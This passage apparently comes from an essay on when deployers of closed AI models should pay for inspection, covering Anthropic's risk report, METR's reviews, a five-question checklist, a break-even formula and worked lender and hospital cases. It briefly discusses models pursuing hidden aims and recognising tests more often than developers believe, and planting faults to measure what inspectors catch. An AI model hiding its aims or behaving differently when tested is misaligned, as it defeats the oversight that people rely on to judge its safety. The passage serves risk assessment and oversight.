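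According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's proposal would cover four areas of risk: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. It would apply only to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and hire at least one independent evaluator. Such testing and auditing need not include a mechanistic account of how a model works.

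In September, Amodei went further and called for slowing the development of frontier models. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, reports that Amodei also argued for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. He conceded that although Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, the company still chooses what to leave out.

The two sides are therefore closer in 2026 than their slogans suggest. Konrad and colleagues would use evidence from inspection where it is the best available, and Amodei now wants mandatory outside testing. The proposal for a 72-hour audit certificate by 2028 is the closest to a legal mandate for inspection. The remaining dispute is over whether anyone should release a very capable model while neither tests nor inspection can rule out hidden aims.

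A review of one company's evidence shows that this is far from settled. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to be severely misaligned, that is, to pursue aims their developers didn't intend. It bases this on experience with earlier models, how Anthropic trained the current ones, and behavioural tests. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

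In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess in October was that the risk of catastrophe had indeed been low in July, which they attributed mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

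The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions. METR had much wider access to non-public data for its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. If limited capability is the main reason to think models are safe, that reason weakens with each more capable model.

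Few deployers can investigate a model's hidden aims themselves, but they can decide what the model is able to do. A model that can only return the word "urgent" or "routine" has far fewer ways to cause harm than the same model with access to patients' records and the hospital's email.

### Five questions before accepting a closed model

A deployer can turn these arguments into a short list of questions. It should answer them in writing, for one particular use, before it signs a contract.

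1. **What are the stakes?** Estimate the worst harm an error could do and how many people it could reach before anyone noticed. At a 1% error rate, Case B's model mislabels about 190 messages a week, so a fault of that size that goes unnoticed for a month affects more than 800.
2. **Can the harm be reversed?** A lender can reconsider a refusal next week. A hospital can't give back the hours lost while a patient with a heart attack waited.
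3. **Can anyone check an output before it takes effect?** A nurse can read a message in two minutes. Nobody can check in advance whether a borrower will repay.
4. **Can the people affected appeal?** They have to know that a model was involved, have somewhere to complain, and reach someone who can change the result.
5. **Who can withdraw the system?** Name the person, the result that would trigger withdrawal, and what staff will use instead the same day.

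The first three answers determine how much opacity is reasonable:

| Possible harm | Can someone check outputs in time? | Reasonable course |
|---|---|---|
| Small or reversible | Yes | Use a closed model and check a sample |
| Small or reversible | No | Use a closed model and follow what happens afterwards |
| Serious and irreversible | Yes | Use a closed model, but check its outputs before acting on them |
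| Serious and irreversible | No | Use a readable model if one performs well enough; otherwise don't let the model decide alone |

A review of the medical debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, supports the distinction between the last two rows. It finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI system that lacks an explanation.

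If the answer to the fourth or fifth question is no, the deployer should fix that first, because even a perfect explanation of the model would not give patients a way to complain or nurses a way to work without the model.

### A break-even test

Some cases will remain close. A deployer can then compare what inspection is likely to save with what it is likely to cost. On purely financial grounds, inspection is worth buying when:

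p × d × H > C + N × e × h

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance in a year that the model has a serious hidden fault | 0.05 |
| d | Share of such faults that only inspection would catch, in time to prevent the loss | 0.3 |
| H | Loss if everyone misses the fault | $20 million |
| C | Yearly cost of inspection | $150,000 |
| N | Decisions a year | 500,000 |
| e | Added error rate, if inspection makes the system less accurate | 0.001 |
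| h | Average harm per added error | $200 |

In this invented example, inspection prevents an expected loss of $300,000 a year (0.05 × 0.3 × $20 million). Inspection costs $150,000 directly, plus $100,000 in extra errors (500,000 × 0.001 × $200). The benefit exceeds the total cost of $250,000, so the company should inspect.

If d is 0.2 instead of 0.3, the benefit falls to $200,000 and the answer reverses. The break-even value is 0.25, so a company in this position should spend its next few weeks finding out what its inspectors can catch.

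Requiring interpretability often adds no errors. For example, a probe that only reads activations leaves the model's outputs unchanged. The requirement adds errors when inspection is only possible with a less accurate model, or when false alarms lead staff to overrule correct outputs.

The chance of a hidden fault is harder to estimate. Suppose a company has run ten similar systems for two years each without a serious fault. By the zero-failure calculation, those 20 system-years are still consistent with a yearly chance of up to 13.9% at 95% confidence. The benefit in the example would be about $834,000 if the chance is 13.9%, but $60,000 if it is 1%. The company should therefore calculate the benefit with both a low and a high value, and rely on the result only if both lead to the same decision.

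An expected loss also doesn't distinguish a rare disaster from a regular expense. The $300,000 a year represents a 1.5% annual chance of losing $20 million, and a company that would go bankrupt from such a loss has good reason to pay more than $300,000 a year to avoid it. For frontier models, some of the feared losses are so large that nobody can estimate H credibly, so the formula is of little use.

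The total loss from a fault doesn't show who suffers it. If a fault mostly harms patients who write in a second language, the total may look small to the hospital even though that group bears nearly all of it. The vendor that decides whether to pay for inspection may bear little of the harm itself.

A lender must give applicants reasons for a refusal, even if doing so costs more than it saves, because the law entitles applicants to them. Many people would say lenders owe applicants reasons even without the law, because someone who is refused a home loan deserves to know that the lender considered the application properly. Organizations should therefore use the break-even test only to decide how much understanding to pay for beyond what people have a right to.

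### The lender's answer

In Case A, a refusal can seriously harm an applicant, but the lender can usually reverse it. Nobody can check a prediction when the model makes it. Applicants can appeal if staff have the authority to change decisions. The lender owns the model, so it can go back to an older one in a day. Given these answers, the lender may keep its boosted trees, along with the explanation tools it needs for its notices anyway.

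Monitoring is the lender's weakest of the six components in Verification Coverage, because the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Each year, it could approve 500 applicants chosen at random from those just below the cut-off and track whether they repay. If 1 in 13 defaults and each default costs €2,000, this would cost about €77,000 a year, less the interest that the others pay.

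The lender can use the break-even test to decide whether to switch to a readable model, as Rudin would advise. Suppose p, d and H have the same values as in the example, with amounts in euros, so readability is worth €300,000 a year. The switch also saves €50,000 in explanation tools, so C is −€50,000. If the readable model causes 300 more defaults among 500,000 applications, e is 0.0006, and at €2,000 per default the added errors cost €600,000. The net cost of €550,000 exceeds the €300,000 benefit, so the lender should keep its trees.

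The answer changes if the readable model causes fewer than 175 extra defaults a year. When the lender compares the two models on its own past loans, it should also check how each affects particular groups, since a lower default rate would not excuse discrimination.

### The hospital's answer

In Case B, a missed emergency can be fatal. But a nurse can check any label by reading the message, so the hospital may use a closed model if it has someone check the riskiest messages soon enough. It should not let the model alone decide that a message about chest pain can wait.

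Contestability is the weakest component here. A patient whose message the model has marked "routine" doesn't know it, and so can't object. The hospital could tell patients that software sorts their messages, give them a button that sends a message straight to a nurse, and record how often patients use it and how often they were right. This would cost much less than inspection and would also reveal errors that the hospital's samples miss.

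The probe in the earlier budget costs the vendor and the hospital together about €73,000 a year. It doesn't change the model's labels, so e is zero. If the yearly chance of a serious hidden fault is 5% and the loss would be €10 million, the probe pays for itself when d is above about 0.15. If better safeguards halve the possible loss, d has to be above 0.29, so limiting the harm can make inspection unnecessary.

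The hospital should check the vendor's figure for d. It could ask the vendor to plant 20 different faults in copies of the model, run the hospital's usual tests on each copy, and then have the inspectors look for the faults. If they find 4 that the tests missed, the best estimate of d is 0.20, but the result is consistent with anything from about 0.06 to 0.44. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. The hospital might reasonably pay for a one-year trial of the probe and make renewal depend on whether it has caught anything that the nurses, the patients and the monthly checks missed.
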